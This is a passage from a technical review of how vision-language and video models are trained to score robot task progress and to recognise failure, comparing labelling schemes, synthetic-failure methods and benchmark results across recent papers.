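To test whether the score carries over to a new robot, Alakuijala and colleagues trained VLC on 698,000 captioned recordings from Open X-Embodiment and used it in Meta-World. Meta-World's simulated robot arm appears in only 0.33% of those recordings. They chose 25 tasks that a policy can reliably learn from Meta-World's hand-written rewards, and trained policies with either a sparse success signal alone or that signal plus VLC's score.

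Policies needed on average 2.1 times as much practice with the sparse reward alone as with VLC's score. This average covers only tasks that policies learned under both rewards, and a few large gains raise it, including sevenfold gains on two tasks. The improvement is more modest in success rates across all 25 tasks, which Alakuijala and colleagues measured at the point in training where the hand-written reward solves each task.

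| Tasks | Sparse reward only | Plus VLC trained on Open X-Embodiment | Plus VLC trained on Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 easier tasks | 53 | 54 | 65 |
| 13 harder tasks | 62 | 72 | 91 |
| All 25 | 58 | 63 | 78 |

The Open X-Embodiment model raised the overall average by 5 points, and each average is uncertain by about 4 points. The easier tasks left little room for improvement because policies learned some of them almost immediately from the sparse reward. The model trained on Meta-World did much better, but its training data came from the same tasks in the same simulator and included 1,600 failed attempts.

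VLC also helped with new tasks in familiar surroundings. After training on 40 Meta-World tasks, it raised success on six others from 41% to 72%. With the same training videos, LOReL reached 59% and RoboCLIP 50%. All of these policies also received the success signal, weighted 50 times as heavily as the learned score. That signal defined success, so VLC only had to guide the robot towards it.

### Where later is not closer

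Suppose the task is now to put two identical red cups in the sink, and the robot's only camera is on its wrist. Lifting a cup and placing it in the sink each count as a quarter of the task. The robot has some trouble but succeeds after 50 seconds.

| Time | What has happened | Label from time | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The attempt begins | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 s | The robot lifts the first cup | 0.10 | 0.25 |
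| 15 s | It has held the cup still for ten seconds | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 20 s | The first cup is in the sink | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 25 s | It reaches for the second cup and misses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 s | It tries again and lifts the cup | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 35 s | The cup falls back onto the counter | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 s | The robot lifts it again | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 50 s | The second cup is in the sink | 1.00 | 1.00 |

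A reward equal to the change in the time label gives the robot 0.2 for the pause, 0.1 for the missed grasp and 0.1 for dropping the cup, even though the drop undid a quarter of the task. VLC's ranking term would allow a flat score during the pause and the miss, but it would penalise the model for correctly lowering the score after the drop.

The two lifts cause a separate problem. At 5 and 30 seconds the wrist camera shows the same thing, a gripper holding a red cup above a counter, but the labels are 0.1 and 0.6. A network that receives only the current picture and minimises squared error will predict the average, 0.35, which is wrong both times. Correct labels would not fix this, because actual progress also differs between the two moments, so the network needs information about what happened earlier.

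A frame's label also depends on how quickly the robot finishes the job. A robot that did the same job without mistakes in 20 seconds would still lift the first cup at 5 seconds, but that frame's label would be 0.25 instead of 0.10. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found this problem in recordings of people folding T-shirts with remotely controlled robot arms. Some shirts took much longer to flatten than others, so a fully flattened shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

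### Labelling the stages

Chen and colleagues' solution was to have people mark where each stage of the task begins and ends. They then calculated the average share of time, $\bar\alpha_k$, that each stage $k$ takes across all recordings. A frame at time $t$ in a stage that runs from $s_k$ to $e_k$ gets the label

$$y_t = \sum_{j<k}\bar\alpha_j + \bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}.$$

For T-shirts, grabbing the shirt takes 5% of the time, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it away 10%. A flattened shirt therefore gets a progress label of 0.35, however long the flattening took. Halfway through the folding time, the label is 0.35 plus half of 0.55, or about 0.63. Labels within a stage still depend on time, so a pause during folding counts as progress, but the error can't carry over into the next stage.

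SARM first predicts the stage and then the progress within it. It receives the first frame of the execution and eight recent frames, one second apart. Chen and colleagues left recordings with serious mistakes out of the training data. They added artificial setbacks by rewinding parts of the videos, a technique from an earlier model called ReWiND.

Chen and colleagues then had a real robot attempt the task 36 times, with 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures, and used each model's scores to sort the attempts into these groups. SARM sorted 35 correctly, ReWiND 27 and LIV 24. VLC, which they had retrained on the T-shirt data, rated all 36 as successes. The ranking term rewards a score that never falls, and the demonstrations contained no deliberate failures to counter this.

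SARM's scores also helped train a folding policy. Chen and colleagues had 200 hours of demonstrations of mixed quality, and they trained the policy to imitate them, giving more weight to the moments where predicted progress rose fastest. Plain imitation of all the recordings folded a flat shirt in 1 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in none. Weighting by SARM's scores raised these counts to 10 and 8, while weighting by ReWiND's scores raised them to 6 and 3. Imitating only the demonstrations that took under two minutes gave 7 and 0, so choosing fast recordings was not enough for the crumpled shirt.

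Each new task needs its own list of stages and people to mark them. *SARM2* (2026) replaces these lists with a classifier that assigns each moment to one of 22 classes of basic movement, which different tasks can share.

### Comparing before and after

Another approach is to predict the change between two pictures instead of the progress in one. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, built VLAC, a vision-language model that takes two images and a task description. It returns a positive number if the later image is closer to the goal and a negative one if it is further away. For frames $i$ and $i+\Delta t$ of a video with $T$ frames, the training label is

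$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i},$$

the share of the remaining time that passes between them. To turn these changes into a running total $v$, VLAC's evaluation applies each one to the work still left, $v_{\text{new}} = v + c\,(1-v)$. If half the task is done and the next comparison returns 0.5, the total becomes 0.75.

Zhai and colleagues trained VLAC on each pair of frames in both orders, so that it learned from as many setbacks as advances. If two frames differ by less than 1% in their pixels, the label is zero, which is correct for most of the pause in the timeline above. But the method mislabels the drop, because it assumes that every training video is an efficient success. The cup falls between 30 and 35 seconds, yet the label is 5/20, or +0.25.

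Zhai and colleagues trained VLAC on more than 3,000 hours of human video and about 1,200 hours of robot video. They then used it to reward real robots learning four tasks, such as unfolding a mat and scooping rice. The robots' policies had already learned from nearly 100 demonstrations, and VLAC also detected when an attempt was complete. The success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts per task. The researchers did not repeat the training with a different reward, so the experiment shows that VLAC's rewards can work on a real robot but does not measure how much its progress scores contributed.

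Tan and colleagues' model, Robo-Dopamine, also compares before and after images, but it is given pictures of the starting scene and the goal too. It outputs a "hop", the signed change in progress between the two moments. According to Zhang and colleagues, people mark key moments in its training videos and software fills in the labels between them, so the labels depend less on elapsed time. Tan and colleagues trained the model on 35 million examples from real robots, simulation and human video, and they convert its output into rewards with a form of potential-based shaping.

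Small errors can add up in both methods. If a model overestimates each change by 0.01, the sum of 30 changes will be 0.3 too high. Comparing two nearby moments can also miss what happened earlier, such as which of two identical cups the robot has already moved.

### Counting the time left

*RynnValue* (2026) still uses time as the label, but predicts the time remaining until completion instead of the fraction elapsed. The reward model scores a state higher when less time remains. A setback can then lower the score, even though the remaining time only decreases within each training video. Across many recordings, more time usually remains when a cup is on the counter than when it is in the air, so a network that learns this average will raise its estimate of the remaining time when the cup falls.

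On one real robot recording, *RynnValue*'s score fell sharply when the robot lost progress and climbed steadily once it recovered. Robometer's progress score barely moved during the setback. RynnValue's developers chose this single example, so it illustrates the method but doesn't establish that RynnValue is generally more accurate.

Remaining time also depends on how fast the robot works. In the timeline above, 45 seconds remain when the first cup leaves the counter, while the robot that works without mistakes has 15 seconds left at the same point. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that speed, pauses and the choice of when to call a task complete all affect *RynnValue*'s labels. To keep the model from relying on elapsed time, they train it on frames sampled at random intervals and shuffled.

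### Labelling the mistakes

None of these methods trains on real mistakes that are labeled as mistakes. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a dataset that labels both mistakes and the stages of each task. It contains 3,156 executions, about 15.7 hours, in which one type of robot either turns parcels label-up or scans and stores medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping an object or closing its gripper on nothing. It recovers every time, so no execution in the dataset ends in failure.

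Wang and colleagues start from stage labels like SARM's and lower them during each marked mistake. The label falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise go below zero, then climbs to reach the stage's final value at the end of the stage. Suppose progress has been rising by 0.01 a frame and has reached 0.60 when a ten-frame mistake begins. The label falls to 0.50. If the stage ends at 0.80 and 30 frames remain, the label then rises by 0.01 a frame again. The size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not how much work it undoes, so a cup that drops in an instant lowers the label very little.

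Their model, REMORA, handles look-alike stages in two ways. It keeps a small memory for each camera and updates it with every frame, so information from early in the execution can affect later scores. It also predicts a probability for each of 201 progress values between 0 and 1 instead of a single number. For the gripper holding a red cup, this distribution might peak at both 0.25 and 0.75. The average, 0.5, would match neither lift. REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate, so if that estimate was 0.6, it returns 0.75.

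Wang and colleagues compared REMORA with a version of SARM trained on the same labels. Error is the average distance between the predicted score and the label, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of an execution's frames by score matches their order by label, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Task | Model | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 |
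| Parcels | SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| Bottles | SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 |

REMORA is clearly more accurate than SARM on parcels, but only one of the 196 parcel executions in the test contains a mistake. On bottles, where 25 of the 120 executions contain mistakes, REMORA's error is only slightly lower and SARM orders the frames better. REMORA's scores are much less jittery on both tasks, which matters when the reward is the difference between successive scores.

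Choosing a peak of the distribution mattered most on the bottles. When Wang and colleagues used the median instead, the error rose from 0.033 to 0.060 and the rank correlation fell to 0.870. On parcels, the median did slightly better. Memory brought a smaller gain on parcels, cutting the error by about 3% compared with the best version given four frames from the last three seconds.

Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on REMORA's scores. Collecting real mistakes from robot executions is also slow. The 1,953 parcel executions contain only 18 mistakes, and most of the bottle mistakes come from sessions in which a person stepped in to correct the policy controlling the robot.

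## How can a model learn what failure looks like from recordings of success?

Researchers can turn recordings of success into examples of failure by rewinding a video, cutting it short or changing its instruction. Some also cause failures on purpose in a simulator.

### Why success alone teaches too little

A model trained only on successes can avoid every training error by always giving the highest score. Progress labels have a similar problem, because a model can fit every successful video by ignoring the images and raising its score steadily from 0 to 1. It would also give a rising score to a robot that waves an empty gripper over the counter.

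In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 17 Meta-World tasks and kept videos of attempts that failed, nearly succeeded and succeeded. They then measured how well a reward model's average scores ranked the three groups, from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the reverse. Video-Language Critic, trained on successful demonstrations of 20 other tasks, got −0.18, although its scores on successful videos of the same 17 tasks had followed the order of the frames fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62.

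### Playing the video backwards

ReWiND, the model that Zhang and colleagues built, learns from two kinds of artificial failure. The simpler kind is a mismatched instruction. If a video of the red cup going into the sink comes with the instruction "fold the blue towel", the correct progress is zero in every frame. For a video $o_{1:T}$ with instruction $\ell$ and an unrelated video $o'_{1:T}$, the loss is

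$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(o_{1:t},\ell)-t/T\big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o'_{1:t},\ell)^2.$$

The second sum forces the model to use the instruction, but it teaches the model little about near misses because a randomly chosen video usually shows a different task.

For near misses, ReWiND rewinds. The training program picks a random frame $i$, plays the video up to that point, then plays the previous $k$ frames in reverse and discards the rest. The labels run backwards too:

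$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}} = \sum_{t=1}^{i}\big(R(o_{1:t},\ell)-t/T\big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],\ell)-\tfrac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2.$$

Suppose a ten-frame recording shows the gripper closing on the red cup at frame 5 and holding it in the air at frame 7. With $i=7$ and $k=3$, the new video shows frames 1 to 7, then 6, 5 and 4, so the cup appears to return to the counter. The progress labels rise to 0.7 and then fall to 0.4. LOReL used swapped images to train a classifier to reject reversed changes, and rewinding also provides a numerical label for how much progress the robot has lost.

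Zhang and colleagues rewound 80% of the training videos. In a tenth of those, they reversed only the last three frames to imitate attempts that almost succeed.

The network is small. A frozen image encoder, DINOv2, turns each of 16 frames into an embedding, and a frozen sentence encoder does the same for the instruction. A four-layer transformer combines these embeddings and outputs a progress score for each frame, using only that frame and earlier ones. Transformers usually need a position marker for each frame, but a model could predict progress from the markers instead of the images, so ReWiND marks only the first frame. This is enough to show which way the video runs.

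The training data combined about 356,000 Open X-Embodiment recordings with five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the setting where the robot would work. A language model also wrote alternative wordings of the instructions for those demonstrations. The table shows the results on the 17 new tasks when Zhang and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time.

| Version of ReWiND | Frame order in successful videos | Order of failed, near-successful and successful attempts |
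|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| No alternative wordings | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| No Open X-Embodiment recordings | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| No demonstrations from the test setting | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Position markers on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Rewinding made a large difference to the last column, though each task had only two videos per group. Marking every frame improved the scores on successful videos but worsened the ranking of failures, as one would expect if the model partly counts frames. A developer who tested only on successes would therefore have chosen the worse model. Without the few demonstrations from the test setting, a model trained on the rewound Open X-Embodiment videos could barely tell failures from successes in that setting.

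### What robots learned from ReWiND

Zhang and colleagues first trained a policy on the demonstrations, using ReWiND's scores as rewards, and then let it practise new tasks described only in words. Each step earned the progress score, and success earned a large bonus. In simulation, an attempt lasted at most 128 steps and the bonus was 200, so the policy could never earn more by stalling at a high score than by finishing.

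On eight new Meta-World tasks, policies reached a success rate of 79% after 100,000 steps of practice, averaged over the middle half of the results. Policies trained with Video-Language Critic's scores reached about half that. Policies that received only the success bonus stayed near zero.

The real robot was a pair of low-cost arms. The five tasks included folding a towel, opening a bin among clutter, and putting "the fruit-colored object" in a box. An hour of practice per task raised average success from 12% to 68% with ReWiND's rewards, and from 8% to 10% with Video-Language Critic's. A person reset the scene for every attempt and judged whether it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues could not replace that judgement with a threshold on ReWiND's score, because the range of scores varied between new tasks. ReWiND also did not help policies that began by confidently doing the wrong task. It gave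 poor scores to a successful demonstration of scrubbing a plate, in which the sponge was partly hidden.

Rewinding a video imitates progress being undone, but it gets the physics wrong. A cup that slips falls fast, tips over and rolls, while a cup in a rewound video descends as smoothly as it rose. Zhang and colleagues accept that some rewound sequences are impossible but argue that these do no harm because a robot will never produce them. That answers the concern about false examples, but every frame of a rewound video still comes from a success, so the model gets no examples of failures such as the blue cup in the gripper or the red cup lying on its side.

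### Changing the instruction and cutting the video

To show a model the wrong cup, it is enough to change the words. A video of the red cup going into the sink is a complete failure at "put the blue cup in the sink". Lee and colleagues used language models to write such counterfactual instructions for the *RoboReward* training set, at several distances from success. They took up to 1,200 recordings from each Open X-Embodiment dataset, corrected the spelling of the instructions, and put each recording through four steps:

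1. GPT-5 mini receives one image per second of video and the original instruction. It describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. The same model plans a different way of falling short for each grade from 1 to 4, using only objects visible in the video.
3. A smaller language model, Qwen3, writes one command per grade, in fewer than 25 words.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the set against the video and the grading rubric. If the grades don't fit, the process starts again.

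Grades in the rubric depend only on the final state. The commands in the right-hand column are invented examples that show how one video of the red cup going into the sink could receive any grade, depending on the command.

| Grade | Meaning | Command for the same video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal | Put the blue cup in the sink |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | Fill the red cup with water from the tap |
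| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | Put the red cup on the rack beside the sink |
| 4 | Right place and intent, one minor requirement unmet | Put the red cup in the sink with its handle towards the tap |
| 5 | All requirements met | Put the red cup in the sink |

The second method, clipping, keeps the instruction but ends the video early, at fixed points. A clip that stops with the cup over the counter shows an unfinished task. GPT-5 mini checks these grades too.

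The process produced most of the 45,072 training examples. Another 7,337 came from RoboArena, where policies had actually failed. Lee and colleagues kept a further 2,831 examples for testing that shared no instructions with the training set, and had a person check each one. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different parts of the data. The figures are the average distance between the predicted and correct grades, so lower is better.

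| Training data | Whole test set | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-VL model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or counterfactual instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Without the synthetic negatives, training made the model worse overall than it was before. The thousands of successful recordings, all graded 5, apparently taught it to give grades that were too high. RoboArena's real failures didn't prevent this on other robots, perhaps because those failures all come from one type of robot arm.

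However, the gain from synthetic negatives partly reflects the model getting better at recognising synthetic negatives. Outside RoboArena, the failures in the test set come from the same process as those in the training set. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, adding tens of thousands of synthetic examples made almost no difference. But the model had already trained on real failures from that robot, so this result doesn't show whether synthetic failures can replace real ones elsewhere.

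Counterfactual instructions teach a model to check which object the robot moved and where that object ended up, but not to recognize clumsy motion, because the robot in the video is always competent. Clipped videos have the same limitation, since they only cut a competent attempt short. Some wrong grades probably also get through, because GPT-5 mini both plans the grades and checks them, and it may misinterpret a video the same way both times.

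### Grouping failures by type

Before these methods, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adapt2Reward*, tried to learn more from a small number of failed attempts that a simulated arm had actually made. They worried that a plain classifier trained on success and failure would tend to memorise the successes it had seen, because there were so few tasks.

Their method sorts each task's failed videos into three clusters by appearance. For the red cup, one cluster might hold attempts that never touch it and another those that drop it. Nobody names the clusters, but each gets a "failure prompt", a short series of learned numbers placed in front of the task description. Contrastive training then pulls each failed video towards the text for its own cluster and away from the plain description, and pushes successful videos away from all the failure texts.

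Yang and colleagues tested the model on four simulated tasks for which it had no robot video, using a planner that picked actions by their predicted score. With human video of six other tasks added to the training data, the planner succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 39% for LIV and 32% for DVD. Neither of those models had trained on failures, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the failure data from that of the prompts. In a separate test, they trained a plain classifier on the same failures. It did worse, and it gave high scores to failed attempts at a new task. Training on a mix of random flailing and near-successes worked better than training on either type of failure alone.

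### Causing failures in simulation

A simulator can produce failures that can't be made by editing a successful video. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a program that plans a successful pick-and-place task in five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place) and then deliberately makes it fail.

| Outcome | What the program does | Progress label |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Turns off obstacle avoidance | Rises until the impact, then falls |
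| Miss | Aims the gripper beside the object | Rises until the gripper closes, then falls |
| Fall | Adds random rotations while the arm carries the object | Rises until the drop, then falls |
| Jitter | Adds small random movements at every step | Scaled down from a normal success |
| Recovery | Causes a collision, then plans a clear path | Drops, then rises again |

The simulator records where every object is, so the program can timestamp each event without human help. The program also checks that each sabotaged attempt failed. A gripper aimed beside the cup sometimes catches it anyway, and the program discards such attempts so they aren't labeled as misses.

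This produced 12,481 executions, only 255 of which show recovery. Fang and colleagues added recordings from a real robot and two other simulators, bringing the total to about 27,000. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to look at the current image and two earlier ones and return a progress score and one word, such as "miss" or "fall".

DenseReward's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.131 when Fang and colleagues left all the failures out of training. Other reward models did worse overall, with errors of 0.230 for the larger RoboReward model and 0.366 for Robometer. But the labels follow DenseReward's own conventions, such as giving lower scores to successful but jittery attempts, which the other models had no chance to learn. On the real-robot recordings, the full DenseReward model's error was 0.259, more than three times its error in the main simulator.

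Fang and colleagues also tested the scores on a real arm with a pretrained policy. At each step, the robot's reward was the score minus 1, which is never positive, so the robot gained nothing by lingering. After 10 to 20 practice attempts, the policy stacked cups in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 6 of 10 when it practised without DenseReward. It put a ball in a basket in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10. With so few trials, these differences could easily be due to chance.

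### What real failures add

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that manufactured failures are not enough and that laboratories should collect and release recordings of robots behaving badly. They tested ReWiND, trained on Open X-Embodiment; Robo-Dopamine; and GVL, which shows a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks it to score each one. On 723 RoboArena tasks, each with two to six executions, they measured how often each model ranked a pair of executions the same way as the human evaluator, which guessing would do half the time.

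The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement was between 52% and 62%. The harder categories are small, with 30 pouring tasks and 47 for tool use, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Videos of individual attempts show what the models missed. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave the attempt high scores. In another, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. Tian and colleagues also report high scores for shortcuts that only look like completing the task. In each case, the robot gets visibly closer to the goal, and what a person would object to takes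 up a small part of the picture.

They then gave GPT-5 examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures brought little or no improvement. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but didn't help with tool use. Adding a score for every frame of the failed video raised accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. They got these scores by having GPT-5 score pairs of executions ten times and keeping a set of scores that agreed with the human preference.

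These are useful gains from a handful of examples, but the failures came from the same tasks that GPT-5 then judged, so the experiment does not show whether such examples would help with a new task. It also tested only one of the three models and supplied the failures only in the prompt, so it does not show how much a model would gain from training on real failures.

### Manufactured or real?

Manufactured failures are easier to produce than real ones, and they can cover many kinds of robot. One recording of the red cup yields four counterfactual instructions and several clips with no further robot time, and the same program works for every robot in Open X-Embodiment. Real failures take robot time, someone has to clean up after them, and some are dangerous. Even datasets devoted to failure rely heavily on simulation. RoboFAC, which Liang and colleagues used to fine-tune Robometer, has 8,960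 simulated failures and 480 real ones.

The spilled nuts show why real failures are useful. A successful pour played backwards shows nuts leaping from the plate into the cup, which teaches a model nothing about spilling. Pairing the video with a new instruction doesn't help either, because the video still contains no spill. A simulator could produce one, but only if someone thought of spilling in advance and the simulator handled loose nuts realistically. Real robots also fail in ways nobody thought of.

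Tian and colleagues consider several objections. One is that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet. They answer that such footage rarely shows robots and doesn't come with human judgements of how bad the behaviour was. Another is that cameras miss important information, such as force and touch. That is true of some failures, but the human evaluators had spotted these ones by eye. A third is that the model could report its uncertainty, which would avoid the need to collect dangerous data. Tian and colleagues reply that nobody can use successes alone to estimate how often a model wrongly approves failures. This seems right, because the estimate requires testing the model on some failures.

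They still want to use synthetic data, preferably in a loop where real failures improve the simulators, the simulators produce many variations, and robots running in the world reveal what is still missing. How to divide a budget between the sources is a separate question. Most studies have looked at one source at a time, but *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) compares several, using a common measure of cost and the same labelling scheme and tests for each.

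Larger collections of failures are also appearing. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) contains 124,354 executions with varied failures across 85 manipulation tasks. Annotations for 29,500 of them mark when each failure happened, its type and whether the robot recovered. On five tasks, policies trained with a reward model that learned from these annotations outperformed policies rewarded only for completing the task.

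## How is a vision-language model turned into a reward model?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. It computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each input token, which is a word or piece of a word. It then uses the last hidden state to compute the probability of every possible next token. A reward can come from the text the model writes, the probability of one particular word, or the hidden states. A written score such as "50%" at least has a stated scale, unlike the embedding distances that *Yuheng* (2026) criticises.

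### Asking whether the task succeeded

The simplest method is to ask a VLM whether the robot completed the task. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues did this in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), with questions such as whether the robot put the red cup in the sink. The answer serves as a sparse reward for any task that can be described in a sentence, but it doesn't measure how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

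*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on full videos of six simulated two-armed tasks, without training the VLM further. The VLM's answers were right 62% of the time, and only a third of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, these figures rose to 63% and 44%. Using the answers to filter training data often made the resulting policies worse, probably because so many failures got through.

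### Guessing the progress of shuffled frames

Ma and colleagues proposed asking for a percentage instead. Their method, GVL, shows the VLM 30 frames from a video together with the instruction. Most of their experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model writes a completion percentage for each frame in turn, so each answer can take the earlier ones into account, which helps keep the scores consistent. Value-order correlation (VOC) is the rank correlation between the scores and the frames' true order in time, from −1 to 1. On one large robot dataset, GVL's scores had a VOC of 0.74, compared with −0.08 when they asked about each frame separately.

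GVL shuffles a video's frames before giving them to the model. When the frames arrive in order, the model tends to output steadily rising percentages whatever the robot does. Ma and colleagues suspect that this comes from pretraining on ordered video. After shuffling, a frame's position carries no information about time, so the model has to use the image itself. The first frame stays in place to show the starting scene. Without it, the direction of time would often be ambiguous, because a cup could plausibly move from sink to counter or from counter to sink.

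Without shuffling, VOC was about equally high for successful and failed attempts, but with shuffling it was mostly high for successes and varied widely for failures. Ma and colleagues therefore used VOC to detect success, accepting any attempt above 0.5. On the six simulated tasks, this gave 71% accuracy, and 71% of the accepted attempts had succeeded. But because VOC measures only order, a robot that moves the red cup smoothly towards the sink and stops halfway could get a perfect VOC. A successful video of a repetitive task such as stirring can also get a low VOC, because its frames have no single correct order.

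GVL needs no training data, though examples in the prompt help. On 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, its median VOC was only 0.12. Adding one solved example, a shuffled video of the same task with the correct percentages, raised the median to 0.37. Videos of people doing the task also helped. On seven real tasks, Ma and colleagues used the scores to weight demonstrations for imitation. The policies did better than plain imitation on four tasks and worse on the two tasks with the lowest VOC.

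GVL takes one call to a large model with 30 images, plus 30 more for each example. The call needs frames from the whole video, so GVL is better suited to finished recordings than to scoring a robot as it moves. GVL also depends on a strong model. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, ran it on 33 robot datasets and got an average VOC of 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.22 and −0.02 with the open models Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B, respectively.

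### The probability of the word "True"

Chen and colleagues suspected that the open models understood the videos but wrote numbers badly. Their method, TOPReward, has the model write nothing. The prompt shows the video so far, states that it shows a robot completing the task, asks whether the statement is true, and ends just before the answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is "True":

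$$r_t = \log p_\theta(\text{``True''} \mid o_{1:t}, \ell).$$

Suppose this probability is 0.01 at the start of an attempt, 0.05 when the red cup leaves the counter and 0.60 when the cup rests in the sink. The logarithms are −4.6, −3.0 and −0.5. To draw a progress curve, TOPReward rescales them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which puts the middle moment at 0.39. Rescaling the probabilities themselves would put that moment at only 0.07, so the logarithm makes early progress easier to see.

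The rescaling works only on a finished video. It also sets the highest score in every attempt to 1, even in failed ones, so Chen and colleagues use the raw values to compare attempts. On 150 successful recordings, the raw value averaged −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the right instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction from another task. The instruction clearly affects the value, but 19% is far too low to be a literal probability of success when every attempt succeeded.

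The wording matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. Using the probability of the instruction's own words worked less well. They think this is because a model gives the word "apple" a high probability whenever an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

Even the prompt's formatting can make the score less accurate. Conversational models normally receive text inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Adding the template cut Qwen3-VL-8B's VOC from 0.95 to 0.50 on three sets of recordings. Google's interface to Gemini always adds a template, which may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with TOPReward (0.43) than with GVL (0.57) on the 33 datasets.

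On the same datasets, TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B reached a VOC of 0.87, compared with 0.22 for GVL with the same VLM. Robometer, a model trained specifically to give rewards, reached 0.84. When Liang and colleagues tested on other videos, TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B reached only about 0.4, while Robometer reached more than 0.9. Differences in prompt formatting could produce a gap this large, but neither paper tests this.

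TOPReward needs no reward training. Each score takes one pass through the model and generates no text, so a 20-point curve takes 20 passes over progressively longer videos. Chen and colleagues used the scores to weight 50 demonstrations for each of six real tasks. Each task had ten trials, with partial credit. Policies trained on the weighted demonstrations earned about 41 points out of 60, compared with 29 for plain imitation.

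### Reasoning before scoring

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng et al., 2026) took the opposite approach and trained a VLM to write more. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous score. It writes a short account of what has changed, whether the change helps and what remains. It then writes a progress score from −100 to 100, where 100 means the task is complete. For the red cup, it might write that the gripper has closed but the cup has not moved, and leave the score unchanged.

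Training this model requires videos with both scores and explanations. In simulation, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into successful demonstrations, so that the robot failed or had to recover. The simulator measured the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to the target. A program turned these distances into a progress score and a templated explanation, which VLMs then reworded. For real recordings, they reversed parts of the video and used frame order as the label. A VLM then received the correct score and wrote an explanation to justify it.

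This produced 1.2 million explanations from 41,000 videos. The full training set, which also included general exercises in spatial reasoning and image comparison, had 4 million explanations and 10 million images and video frames. The starting model was Qwen3-VL-8B.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the explanations and scores. The score makes up only a few of the tokens in each answer, so this stage mostly teaches the model to write good explanations. In the second stage, the model wrote several answers to each example, and reinforcement learning made the better ones more likely. Each answer earned up to 0.5 for correct formatting, plus

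$$1.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\hat p_t-p_t|}{\tau}\right)$$

for accuracy, where $\hat p_t$ is the predicted score, $p_t$ the correct one, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the reward shrinks as the error grows. Policies trained with the final model succeeded more often than those trained with the first-stage model.

Schroeder and colleagues use the progress score itself as the reward, rather than the change in it. This would encourage the robot to stall if success ended the attempt. But every attempt on their real robot lasts 20 steps, so if it finishes early, it keeps collecting the highest reward.

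SOLE-R1 was tested on 40 tasks in which the robot started with random movements and received no reward other than the model's. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 supplied the reward and 5 when Gemini did. Newer versions have since replaced both of these general models. Reward models that score without reasoning did worse still. One of them, *Large Reward Models* (2026), which predicts progress from robot video, produced almost no successes. These models also differ from SOLE-R1 in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A better comparison is with a version of SOLE-R1 trained to give only the score. Its scores were flatter and noisier, often failing to rise at small but important moments such as the gripper closing on an object, and robots learned less from them.

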